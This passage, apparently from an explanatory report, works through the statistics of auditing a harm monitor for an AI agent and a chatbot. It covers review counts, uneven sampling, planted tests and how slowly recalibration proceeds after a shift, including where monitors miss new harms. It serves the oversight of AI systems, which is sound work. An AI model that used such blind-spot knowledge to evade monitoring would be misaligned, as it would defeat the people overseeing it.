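To find what the monitor misses, the company has to review steps at random, which takes a lot of work if harm is rare. As shown earlier, 95% confidence in a 5% limit requires at least 59 independent harmful cases. If 1 in 10,000 steps is harmful, auditors would need to review about 590,000 steps to find that many on average. At a minute each, that is nearly 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person. To be 95% sure of finding 59 cases, they would need to review roughly 730,000 steps.

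| Base rate | Reviews to find 19 harmful cases | Reviews to find 59 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 500 (the company's agent) | 9,500 | 29,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 (the chatbot described earlier) | 190,000 | 590,000 |

Once it has these cases, the company doesn't need to know how harm has shifted. It can keep its old examples as references, score the new cases against them, and set the threshold from the new scores alone. With 19 cases, the 5% limit holds on average again, and with 59 it holds with 95% confidence, as long as harm stays as it was during the audit. Unlike reweighting, this works even if the new cases include kinds of harm that no old example resembles, but the threshold may then have to be very large.

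A smaller audit can check for a serious failure, but even that takes many reviews when harmful outputs are rare. In the chatbot example, a million outputs include 100 harmful ones, and the monitor misses five. Suppose a shift raises the number of misses to 25. Reviewers who check 100,000 of the outputs that raised no alarm would find two or three of these misses on average, with about a 7% chance of finding none.

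The company can learn more from each review by sampling unevenly. For example, it could check one in ten of the steps just outside the alarm region and one in 1,000 of the rest, then count each miss it finds as 10 or 1,000. The estimate is still right on average. But new kinds of harm may be far from all the stored examples, where the company samples least, and a single miss found there would add 1,000 to the estimate. A language model could lower the cost by doing the first round of checking, but the audit would then exclude any harm the model failed to flag. Planted test cases cost even less, but they measure the miss rate only for harms that someone has already thought of.

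Reviews also take time, which limits how quickly the company can recalibrate after a shift. Its agent takes 10,000 steps a week, so even if reviewers checked every one, finding 59 harmful steps would take about three weeks. If they checked one step in ten, it would take more than half a year, and harm that changed every few months would change again before they had finished.
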